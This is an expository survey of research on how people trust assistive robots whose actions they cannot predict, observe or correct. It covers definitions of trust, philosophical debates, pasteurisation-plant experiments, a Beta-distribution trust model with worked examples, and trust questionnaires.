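# Trust in robots whose actions users cannot fully predict or check

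## What does it mean to trust a robot you cannot check?

Researchers in engineering psychology, robotics and philosophy study why people trust a robot to act for them when they cannot be sure of the result, and whether they are right to do so. Much of the early research dealt with pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, who work alongside automatic controllers. Researchers have since turned to robots that guide, feed or carry disabled people, or help them at home. These users often have less chance than a pilot to see what the machine is doing or to take over from it.

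*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with six blind participants of a suitcase-shaped robot that visitors hold by the handle as it guides them through a museum. When the robot stops, as it does in a busy hall, a language model uses a camera image to generate a one-sentence reason, for instance that about three people stand ahead, facing away. The visitor hears this through a speaker worn around the neck and can wait, ask the people to move, or press a button that makes the robot ask. But the robot often mistook queues for crowds, so a visitor could end up asking people to move when she should have joined the queue. One participant came to interpret the robot's small movements back, forward and to the left as a search for a way round, so she waited. She may well have been right, but she could not look to check.

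### Three ways of not knowing

A user who cannot check a robot may be unable to predict what it will do next, observe what it has done, or correct it in time. Any one of these problems can occur without the others. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014), a method for designing robots that work jointly with people, sets out three corresponding requirements. Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on a machine's actions when they plan their own. Observability means that they can perceive its relevant status and what it has registered about the task and surroundings. Directability means that they can influence its behaviour, by a command or even a warning. Because too much information can also be a problem, the method calls for only enough of each to support the particular way the person and the machine depend on each other.

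Sighted and able-bodied people can have the same difficulties with robots. *Coactive Design* cites a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to tell one problem from another. Some of its choices puzzled them, and they could not step in because only the robot could perform certain actions.

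An impairment can make it harder to predict a robot's actions, check their results or correct them. A sighted person walking beside the museum robot can see the crowd thicken and expect the robot to stop, while a blind person may learn that it has stopped only when the handle goes still. In *R2 Where Are You?*, Johnson, Feltovich and Bradshaw (2008) imagine a household robot told to fetch a toolbox and turn off the kitchen water. It reports that it cannot verify that the water is off, so its owner walks to the sink and tries the tap to confirm that it is. An owner who could not leave bed or turn a tap would have only the robot's report. Motor impairment probably matters most for correction. Someone with little use of their arms may see where a feeding robot's spoon is heading but be unable to reach the stop switch before it arrives.

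A robot's design, and not only the user's body, can make it hard to check or stop. A warning light is useless to a blind user, and a small stop button on a touchscreen is little better for someone whose hands shake. An earlier version of the museum robot announced obstacles and exhibits but took no questions, and Hata and colleagues added a button that describes the scene on request. Yet their written instructions for the messages about stops ruled out phrases such as "I do not know" and "I cannot judge". A blind user therefore hears guesses and facts in the same tone, and cannot check a doubtful message by looking at the scene, as a sighted user could.

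### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) identifies the two definitions that research on trust in AI cites most often. The older one comes from a management studies paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, because it expects the other to do something it considers important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". That last clause makes the definition attractive for robots that users cannot watch.

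Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but this makes them less willing to risk speaking up. However, their account concerns relationships with another party who seems to act "with volition", and users may well disagree on whether a feeding arm or a powered wheelchair fits that description.

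Lee and See's (2004) review of research on people and automatic systems, *Trust in automation*, instead defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They place this attitude in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude guides an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They sort the evidence for such beliefs into what the machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why someone built it (purpose). The museum visitor, for example, may believe that the robot found a way through yesterday's crowds. This belief leads to a favourable attitude, then to an intention to let the robot find the way, and then to holding on and waiting.

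In this scheme, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act. Trustworthiness is how capable and dependable the robot actually is at a given task in given conditions, so it is a property of the robot and not a step in the chain.

Distinguishing trust from use matters because either can occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it. Use without trust matters more for disabled users. Mayer and colleagues observe that people may cooperate with someone they do not trust because they lack alternatives. A person whose only alternative to a feeding robot is waiting for a carer may use the robot at every meal without ever coming to trust it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), an essay on trust as a moral relationship, points out that many AI systems reach people who have limited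 choice, voice or recourse. The fact that these people use a system is weak evidence that they trust it.

The fact that a user doesn't check a robot is also weak evidence of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the idea that the more one person monitors another, perhaps after a certain threshold, the less they trust them. This idea assumes that someone who doesn't monitor could have done so. If a user never checks a robot because checking is impossible, the lack of checking isn't evidence that they trust or distrust it.

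Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two definitions by treating them as consecutive steps. A person weighs the attitude that Lee and See describe against perceived risk, which produces the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe. Actual use comes after both. By perceived risk they mean what the person expects to gain or lose without the machine's help, so someone can judge a machine accurately and still decide badly. In their example, an outdated navigation system recommends a detour, and the driver takes it out of low confidence in their own sense of the route, although staying on the interstate would be better. A blind traveller who overrates the danger of walking with a cane could make the same mistake with a robot, even if they understand its limits well.

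Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledge. Under shared control, the user's input and the robot's decisions together determine what happens. Under delegation, the user hands the robot a subtask, such as asking people to move, but keeps the overall decision. Levels-of-autonomy scales rank machines by how much they do without a person. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) consider these scales insufficient for design because they take too little account of how people and machines depend on each other.

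### When trust matches the robot

Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do calibration. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's capability, and specificity, which is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or moment.

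An example shows how these differ. Suppose a guide robot completes 95 of every 100 walks without help in empty corridors, and 60 of every 100 in a crowded hall. Trust is an attitude, but the success rate a user expects can serve as a measure of it.

| | Empty corridor | Crowded hall |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's success rate | 95% | 60% |
| User A expects | 80% | 75% |
| User B expects | 75% | 40% |

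User A has poor resolution, since a 35-point fall in capability moves A's expectation by only 5 points. A distrusts the robot by 15 points in the corridor and overtrusts it by 15 points in the hall. If A walks equally often in both places, A's average expectation is 77.5%, the same as the robot's average success rate. A researcher who asked only about the robot in general would conclude that A's trust was perfectly calibrated. User B has good resolution, since B's expectation falls by the full 35 points, but it is 20 points too low in both places.

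Trust can also vary in specificity. With high functional specificity, a user might trust the robot's steering but doubt its descriptions of obstacles. With high temporal specificity, the user's trust would fall at noon, when visitors fill a corridor that was empty at ten. People who cannot check the robot are likely to find this specificity hard to achieve. Long use can teach them the robot's average performance, but they often cannot perceive the conditions that push it below average.

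Overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, two terms that Lee and See take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate the assumptions a system depends on and rely on it where they should not. In one of Lee and See's examples, the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurs when people reject what a system can do, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

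User A risks misuse in the crowded hall. User B may leave the robot at home even though it would have worked well in the corridors. These are only tendencies, because the rest of the chain also affects what each user does. If B has no other way to get to work, B may use the robot every day without trusting it. The word "misuse" also fits some users better than others. Someone on the Royal Majesty could have taken over, but a blind person whose robot leads them into a crowd may have had no warning in a form they could perceive.

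### Trust or mere reliance?

Lee and See count machines among the things people can trust. Many philosophers disagree, for reasons that go back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier describes trust as reliance on another's good will toward oneself, rather than on their habits or fears. People react differently when these kinds of reliance fail. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Baier also describes customers who must keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, and comments, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point about betrayal to objects. An alarm clock that breaks may disappoint its owner but does not betray them.

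There are two objections to defining trust as reliance on another person's good will. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim, and people seem to trust strangers without assuming good will. Later philosophers have proposed other conditions instead, such as that the trusted person has made a commitment, or is ready to respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. These conditions do not help a robot qualify for trust, since each still requires the trusted party to be an agent.

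*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by social scientists and roboticists, describes trust between people as a mutual commitment. It exposes each person to betrayal, involves deferring to the other's judgment, and entitles both to make demands. A robot meets none of these conditions, and it would be odd to tell one, "Treat me the way I deserve to be treated!" According to the paper, a sociologist could fairly conclude that robotics researchers who believe they are studying trust are studying something else.

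*Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by Nguyen, accepts Baier's test but rejects the conclusion that only agents pass it. Nguyen argues that to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. Strong evidence can still overturn it. Nguyen's main example is rock climbing. A novice hanging from a rope may be full of worry despite having read that modern ropes do not break in normal use. That novice relies on the rope without trusting it. One training method has climbers jump off repeatedly from a short way above their last anchor, until falling bores them and they stop thinking about the rope.

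Nguyen also uses this to explain betrayal. He argues that people stop questioning things in order to make them part of their own functioning, so when one fails, the shock resembles that of a failing memory or an unsteady hand. A sudden fault in a car's steering therefore provokes a sharper reaction than a collapsing bookshelf, which is merely annoying. He lists wheelchairs and walking sticks among the objects whose failure he expects people to feel most strongly, which puts assistive robots close to the centre of his theory.

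Those who side with Baier can reply that the grievance concerns the people behind the device. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* gives a moral reason to keep the two apart, because talk of trustworthy machines can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions that make them. This matters to someone who has been hurt by a robot and wants an answer from somebody.

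Nguyen's best response is that trusting a maker does not settle whether to trust the object. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether it will hold after all its past use, and the manufacturer's good intentions do not guarantee that it will. The same is true of a guide robot with a scratched camera. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work internally. *Contextual Trust* (2023) raises a different problem with the account, which is that an absence of questioning does not by itself explain the feeling that often comes with trust. It solves this by requiring that the person have a stake in the outcome, as a disabled user of an assistive robot easily does.

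The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind directed at people, and he does not think objects are open to moral criticism. Wacquez and colleagues end by proposing a broader notion of trust as a practical, largely unreflective way of engaging with the world, and they cite studies in which people react to a robot's failures much as they do to a person's. Research on trust in automation can proceed without settling this dispute, since trust as Lee and See define it is an attitude that requires neither good will nor an end to questioning, so a person can trust a robot moderately and still check it.

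Nguyen's climber is in one respect a poor model for users who cannot check, though. The climber falls, feels the rope hold, and stops worrying for a good reason. Someone who cannot tell whether the robot did its job has no such experience to rely on. That person may stop asking because there is no way to find out, and to an observer this can look just like the climber's trust.

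## How do people come to trust a machine?

A blind person who gets a guide robot has reasons to trust or distrust it before the first walk. The manufacturer has said what the robot is for, an instructor may have explained how it finds its way, and another blind person may have recommended it. After a few weeks, the owner can also judge the robot by how their walks have gone. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied how people turn such evidence into trust, though mostly with machines whose operators could see the results on a screen.

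### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the evidence people use in deciding whether to trust a machine into performance, process and purpose (what the machine does, how it works and why someone built it). The division goes back to work Lee did with Neville Moray in 1992. Performance evidence includes the machine's past record and what it is doing now, but a good record at one task is weak evidence of how well it will do another.

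Process evidence concerns whether how the machine works suits the situation. A user who knows that a robot finds obstacles with a camera can predict, before seeing it fail, that it will do worse in the dark. Purpose evidence includes whether the person is using the machine for what its designers intended. A robot built for museum floors may work very well there but be a poor choice for crossing a road.

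People also infer one kind of evidence from another. After a month of smooth walks, a user may infer that the obstacle detection works, and from an explanation of the obstacle detection, how the robot will do in a building it has never entered. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict with each other or with experience. They also report that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several kinds of evidence and fragile when it rests on one.

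Users who cannot check a robot's results lack much of the evidence about its performance, or get it only from the robot's own reports. They can still learn how the robot works and what it is for, but they would normally correct mistaken ideas about either by seeing how it performs. An owner who wrongly believes that the robot detects glass doors can go on believing it until the robot encounters one.

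### Analysis, analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe three ways people form trust from evidence. In the analytic way, a person estimates how likely the machine is to succeed and what the consequences of success or failure would be, then revises these estimates with experience. Lee and See think this account is useful for working out how much trust would be justified, but they doubt that people actually come to trust this way, since even experts seldom make such calculations consciously.

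Analogy takes less effort. The person puts the machine in a category and gives it the trust that the category seems to deserve. For example, people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Reputation works similarly, by passing on other people's judgments. Lee and See cite an experiment on warning signals in which false alarms made people slower to respond, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. Trust of this kind can collapse when circumstances stop being normal or when the category turns out to be wrong.

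Lee and See give most weight to emotion. In their account, people respond emotionally when a machine confirms or violates their expectations, and this emotion affects their reasoning more than the reverse. They quote a boiler operator who could once tell how the boiler was running from its noise and smells and the colour of the fire. After computers took over, the operator said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

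Someone who cannot observe results can still use all three routes, but each provides less information. They have to base their analysis on data from others, such as a maker's test results or a therapist's log. They probably rely mostly on analogy, which can mean asking other owners, trusting a hospital's approval, or comparing the robot with a guide dog. But a robot's reputation may come from people whose circumstances differ from the user's. For example, a reviewer with steady hands might praise a feeding robot's stop button that a user with a tremor may not be able to press.

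A blind user feels every jerk of the handle, but people's feelings about risk also depend partly on what they have learned from results. Lee and See describe a gambling task in which healthy participants began to avoid risky choices, and showed a stress response in the skin ahead of them, before they recognised that those choices were risky. These participants had seen themselves lose. A user who never hears of the losses cannot acquire that early warning and is left responding to surface cues, which can strongly affect trust. In the website research that Lee and See review, visitors trusted sites more for quick responses and photographs of the organisation, neither of which has much to do with whether a site is any good. A steady handle and a pleasant voice could increase trust in a robot in the same way.

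### Experiments in a simulated dairy

Much of the early experimental evidence comes from a simulated plant for pasteurising milk, which Jieun Lee rebuilt and described in a doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. If the milk leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, a valve lets it through as finished product. Hotter milk is burnt and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator adjusts the steam by hand and can set the pump rate or leave it to an automatic controller. Experimenters can give the pump a fault of known size and watch whether operators take over from the controller.

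Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports two experiments with this plant. The faults were either in the pump's control, which made it run at a different rate from the one requested, or in its display, which showed the wrong rate. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust significantly, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a pump spread to its other function, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and did the work by hand when they distrusted it.

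According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large constant one, because operators can learn to compensate for an error that is always the same. Learning to compensate is harder for people who cannot see the results. If a guide robot always stops half a metre too far to the left of a door, its blind owner has to find the door by hand several times before the pattern becomes clear.

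In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants ran two pumps and a heater for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. They could set each device to manual or automatic, and they rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust ratings rose slowly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

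John Lee found in his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that both temporary and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with the effect largest at first and then shrinking. Trust falls and then recovers after a temporary fault, but with a permanent fault it keeps falling until the operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. Trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment, although Jieun Lee cites later studies of automated driving in which it returned to its earlier level after further trouble-free use.

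Jieun Lee's replication makes it harder to generalise from the dairy findings. Twelve male students in Japan went through the training, and nine provided usable data. They left the pump on automatic 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in Muir and Moray's study. A display with random errors lowered trust from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but faults in the pump's control had no clear effect of their own. FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, records this one, published in 2021, as failed.

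Part of the disagreement concerns which kind of evidence comes first. Muir expected trust in machines to grow as trust between partners seems to, starting with the predictability of particular acts, then general dependability, and finally faith about the future. Muir and Moray found the reverse order. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. Lee and See sensibly suggest that there is no fixed order and that people use whatever information they have. Muir and Moray's operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything. A new owner of an assistive robot is usually in the same situation, and one who cannot observe the robot's results may remain in it.

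One possible reason the control faults did not lower trust is that participants failed to notice them. In interviews afterwards, some of Jieun Lee's participants could not identify the errors, and even those who had noticed something wrong could not say whether the control or the display was at fault. The thesis also mentions that the rebuilt plant ran at lower pump rates than the original, which may have made the faults harder to spot.

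### Self-confidence

An operator who distrusts an automatic pump still has to judge whether manual control would be better. John Lee had operators rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control in the opposite case. A time-series model combining these ratings with each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the three controllers.

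Errors reduce trust in a machine more when its users think they can manage without it. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which mistakes reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another study they cite, people were more confident in themselves than in an equally good automatic system whose performance was copied from their own.

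In interviews, Jieun Lee's participants said they had found the manual task difficult and expected the automatic pump to get them a better score. Some of their heavy use of automation may therefore reflect low self-confidence more than high trust.

None of these experiments involved people who were unable to do the task by hand. For someone who cannot lift a spoon, confidence in manual control has no bearing on whether to use a feeding robot, because the only alternative is a carer. A blind person with excellent cane skills is more like the dairy operators, because they can get to the shop without the robot. They would probably give up on an unreliable guide robot sooner than someone who lost their sight last year.

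### People who stop using a machine stop learning about it

Trust and use affect each other. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use a system they distrust, and if they don't use it, they see little of what it can do, so their trust has little chance to grow. How serious this is depends on the machine. If a device points out possible targets on a screen, even someone who ignores its advice can compare it with the raw picture. But people can see what an automatic pump controller can do only while it is running the pump. Lee and See suggest that trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment partly because operators who had switched to manual control could not see that the controller was working again.

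Most assistive robots, like the pump, can be judged only by using them. People can't find out how well a robot feeds them without letting it feed them. Small initial differences between users can therefore grow large. Lee and See imagine two operators with slightly different predispositions. One engages the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it much more, while the other chooses manual control and trusts it less and less. Early experience can also affect later trust. In a study they cite, people who first met a system when it was unreliable still trusted it less, and relied on it less, after it had improved.

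High trust can also create a loop. People who trust a machine highly tend to monitor it less, so they can miss occasional faults and trust it even more. Careful operators can break out of this loop by checking more often, but that doesn't help users who cannot observe the results. Continued use does not guarantee that these users learn what the robot is doing wrong. A person who depends on a robot for every meal never stops using it, so they will never fall into the first loop, but they may well be in the second.

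### Disposition, situation and learning

Jieun Lee summarises three layers of trust in automation that Hoff and Bashir proposed in a 2015 review of studies published between 2002 and 2013. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as workload and perceived risk, and on the person's state at the time, such as mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge. People form initial learned trust before they use a system, from a brand's reputation or from similar devices, and their dynamic learned trust changes as they see how the system performs. The system's design, including its appearance and transparency, affects how people perceive that performance.

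*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) gives a recent example of dispositional trust. Among the 24 people in its main analysis, those who started with more negative attitudes to robots trusted the robot less after working with it. The robot's behaviour had a larger effect, since people rated a responsive version about 16 points higher than the control version on one trust questionnaire and 14 points higher on another.

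Being inclined to trust is different from being gullible. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at matching their trust to what a machine can do. They also report that disposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. If a user never gets clear feedback, the situation stays ambiguous, and disposition may keep shaping trust for years.

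Peter Hancock and colleagues have tried to measure how much each kind of factor matters. They published a first meta-analysis of trust in robots in 2011 and another in 2021, which covered 142 studies with 7,458 participants. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which calls the 2021 analysis the most comprehensive of its kind, gives these correlations with trust:

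| Factor | Correlation (r) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

Individual characteristics, such as the propensity to trust, correlated with trust at 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two measures have in common, so performance shares about 36% of its variance with trust, and individual characteristics share about 5%.

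A robot's performance can affect a person's trust only if the person has some evidence of it. For users who have little, the figure of 0.60 for performance is probably too high, and the robot's other attributes and whatever the user brought to the first meeting may matter more than the table implies.

### A model of trust as a running count

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) turns some of these findings into a mathematical model. The model was designed to reproduce three regularities in earlier experiments: a person's current trust depends on their trust a moment earlier, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust settles down over repeated use.

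They describe a person's trust at any moment with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the curve. One can think of a as the weight of the evidence in the robot's favour and b as the weight of the evidence against it. The model's prediction of trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = a / (a + b)

The starting values of a and b represent what the user believed beforehand. Each success then adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. For example, a user might start with a = b = 2, with each success adding 1 to a and each failure adding 2 to b.

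| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 8 successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After 1 failure | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| After 10 more successes | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |

One failure cancels ten successes here, even though it weighs only twice as much as a success. The number of successes needed to make up for a failure is the weight of a failure divided by the weight of a success, multiplied by a/b, so trust takes longer to repair when it is higher. At the start, when a and b were equal, two successes would have made up for a failure. Trust also settles as evidence accumulates on both sides. A second failure at the end of the table would lower trust by only 0.06, to 0.77, about half as much as the first one did.

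If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, the starting values eventually stop mattering. Trust approaches rs / (rs + (1 − r)f), where s is the success weight and f is the failure weight. With equal weights this is r, so trust ends up calibrated. With a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 2, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time approaches 0.82. Someone who takes failures twice as seriously as successes will therefore keep trusting the robot slightly less than its success rate warrants, however long they use it and however clearly they see what it does.

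Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people (average age 24) who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the pictures the drones sent back. The drones' automatic threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared this with two other models, which they had adapted to use only the robot's record of performance. One, based on Lee and Moray's model, had an error of 0.101, and the other had an error of 0.139. The fitted weights were generally larger for failures than for successes.

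The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved much as the equations predict, "oscillators" swung between higher and lower trust, and "disbelievers" kept their trust low throughout. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did.

### Failures that nobody notices

The equations count what the robot did, on the assumption that the person saw it. The numbers in the following example are invented and do not come from Guo and Yang. A household robot puts a disabled person's medicines into a dispenser. It gets 40 doses right and 10 wrong, so it is 80% reliable. The user starts with a = b = 2 and gives successes and failures a weight of 1 each.

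If the user finds out about every mistake, a rises to 42 and b to 12, and trust ends at 0.78, close to the robot's true reliability. If six of the ten mistakes pass for successes, because the user cannot read the labels and feels no different afterwards, a rises to 48 and b only to 6. Trust then ends at 0.89, even though the user has responded reasonably to the evidence they had.

More experience makes this worse. After 400 correct doses and 100 wrong ones, with the same share of mistakes hidden, trust would be 0.92. Long use brings the user closer to the wrong number and makes them surer of it, when it would normally bring trust closer to the truth. Users can also err in the other direction. A blind person may count a success as a failure when their guide robot stops for an obstacle they cannot detect.

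Cautious users cannot reliably correct for hidden mistakes by giving failures more weight, because they do not know how many mistakes they are missing. If failures weigh 2 instead of 1, a user's trust after the first 50 doses, with six mistakes hidden, comes to 0.83, which is nearly right, but only by luck. If the same user saw every mistake, their trust would be 0.66, which is too low.

### What the model leaves out

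Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the robot's ability is constant, each result is either a success or a failure, and the person learns the result immediately. The last assumption can easily fail, as it does in one of their own examples. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical check-up without having registered that the doctor has moved the appointment. The person discovers the mistake only on arriving at the surgery. If the robot had forgotten an optional check-up, the person might never have found out.

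The order of events doesn't affect the model's final level of trust, since ten failures followed by forty successes produce the same a and b as the reverse. Yet in Lee and See's review, people whose first experience was of an unreliable system continued to trust it less. The model also gives every failure the same weight, whether the robot spills some water or drops its user, and whether or not the user could have predicted it. Nor do the equations produce a steep drop in trust once reliability falls below a certain level, though Lee and See mention some evidence of one, at 60%, 70% or 90% depending on the study.

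People's trust also depends on their own results, not only on whether the machine was right. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice from an automated aid. Bad advice lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, and good advice raised it more when their first choice had been wrong. If this carries over to robots, people who could not do a task alone may gain more trust from each apparent success than people who could. Trust would then grow faster in the medicine example.

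The model's updates do not use evidence about process and purpose, although such evidence may affect the starting values. The model also leaves out what other people say. *TIP* (2023), which covers teams of several people and several robots, draws on the reputation systems of online shops, where a buyer can learn about a seller they have never dealt with. When a user cannot see the robot's mistakes, most of the failures added to b may be ones reported by a neighbour or carer who can see them.

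Finally, the model doesn't account for people who stop using the robot. All of Guo and Yang's participants, including the disbelievers, completed their 100 trials. At home, someone whose first three walks with a guide robot go badly can stop using it, and a and b then stay the same after the third walk, even if a software update later fixes the problem.

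## How do researchers measure trust in a robot?

Guo and Yang could fit their equations because 39 people rated their trust after every trial. Korpan notes in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) that trust cannot be observed directly, so researchers either ask people about it or infer it from their behavior. The two methods can produce different results for the same robot, and both are harder to interpret when users cannot check the robot or do without it.

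### Three questionnaires

The questionnaire that researchers now use most to measure trust in AI comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". The wording fits almost any machine, but deception requires something like an intention. A user who thinks a robotic feeding arm is incapable of deceit will reject the statement that it is deceptive, and the usual scoring counts that answer as trust.

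Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale (2000) is worded for a machine that gives advice. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* reproduce its 25 items, which cover reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. One faith item is "When the system gives unusual advice I am confident that the advice is correct." According to Aalto University's guide, *Human Computer trust*, the scale's emotional components are the strongest indicators of trust.

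The faith items suit people who cannot check a robot, since they ask what someone believes while still unsure. The attachment items suit them less well. One asks whether the person would feel a sense of loss if they could no longer use the system, and someone who would then have to wait for a carer again might well agree, whether or not they trusted the robot.

In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT; Ullman and Malle, 2019), people rate how well 16 words or phrases describe a robot, from 0 to 7. Half concern capability and reliability ("skilled", "consistent"), and half concern moral character ("sincere", "has integrity"). A later version has 20 items, including four on benevolence, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill". These four items cover the good will that Baier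 thought trust requires. Respondents who find it absurd to rate a robot on such a quality can tick "Does Not Fit", and the scoring leaves that item out.

Many people think questions about sincerity and ethics do not apply to robots. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) gave 78 people a story about a robot guide in a burning building and let them mark questionnaire items as not applicable. On average, people who rated the robot's sincerity and ethics marked 34.3% of the items as inapplicable to robots in general, and nearly half rejected "principled". People who rated its capability and reliability marked an average of 6.7%. The rejections changed in a second study, in which a humanoid robot played a game. A moral trust score for a powered wheelchair may therefore be based on the few words that a respondent thought made sense.

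### Do the questionnaires work?

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian scale on 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car behaving well or badly. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, because ratings of the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated. One dimension fitted the new data poorly, and two fitted better. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the favourable and unfavourable items separately. They call the second score distrust, meaning suspicion and wariness, not trust that falls short of what the machine can do.

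Separate scores for trust and distrust should help when users cannot check a robot's actions. A blind person may be confident in a guide robot and still wary of it, because they would not see a mistake coming. A single average would make that person look the same as someone with no strong feelings. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also tested the scale and found that the item "I am wary of the system" correlated almost equally with the trust items and the distrust items.

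That paper also introduced a three-item version for studies that measure trust repeatedly. In its validation of the full scale, people responded to written stories and reported what they intended to do, so it did not test whether scores predict reliance on a real machine. Neither validation can show whether the scale works the same way for disabled people, because the only personal details the two teams report collecting for the full scale were age, gender, and either country of residence or education.

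Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the trust questionnaires they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), on the Jian scale, warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that even the Jian scale's original wording skews answers toward the positive.

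The HRI Scale Database, a website on human-robot interaction (HRI), scores how well researchers developed their questionnaires. The Jian scale gets 46 out of 100, partly because, according to the database's reviewers, its developers did not report how they turned words about trust into statements. The first version of Ullman and Malle's measure gets 62 and the second gets 23. The second score is weaker evidence of poor development than it seems, because the database rates individual papers and the paper it rated for that version is a short summary.

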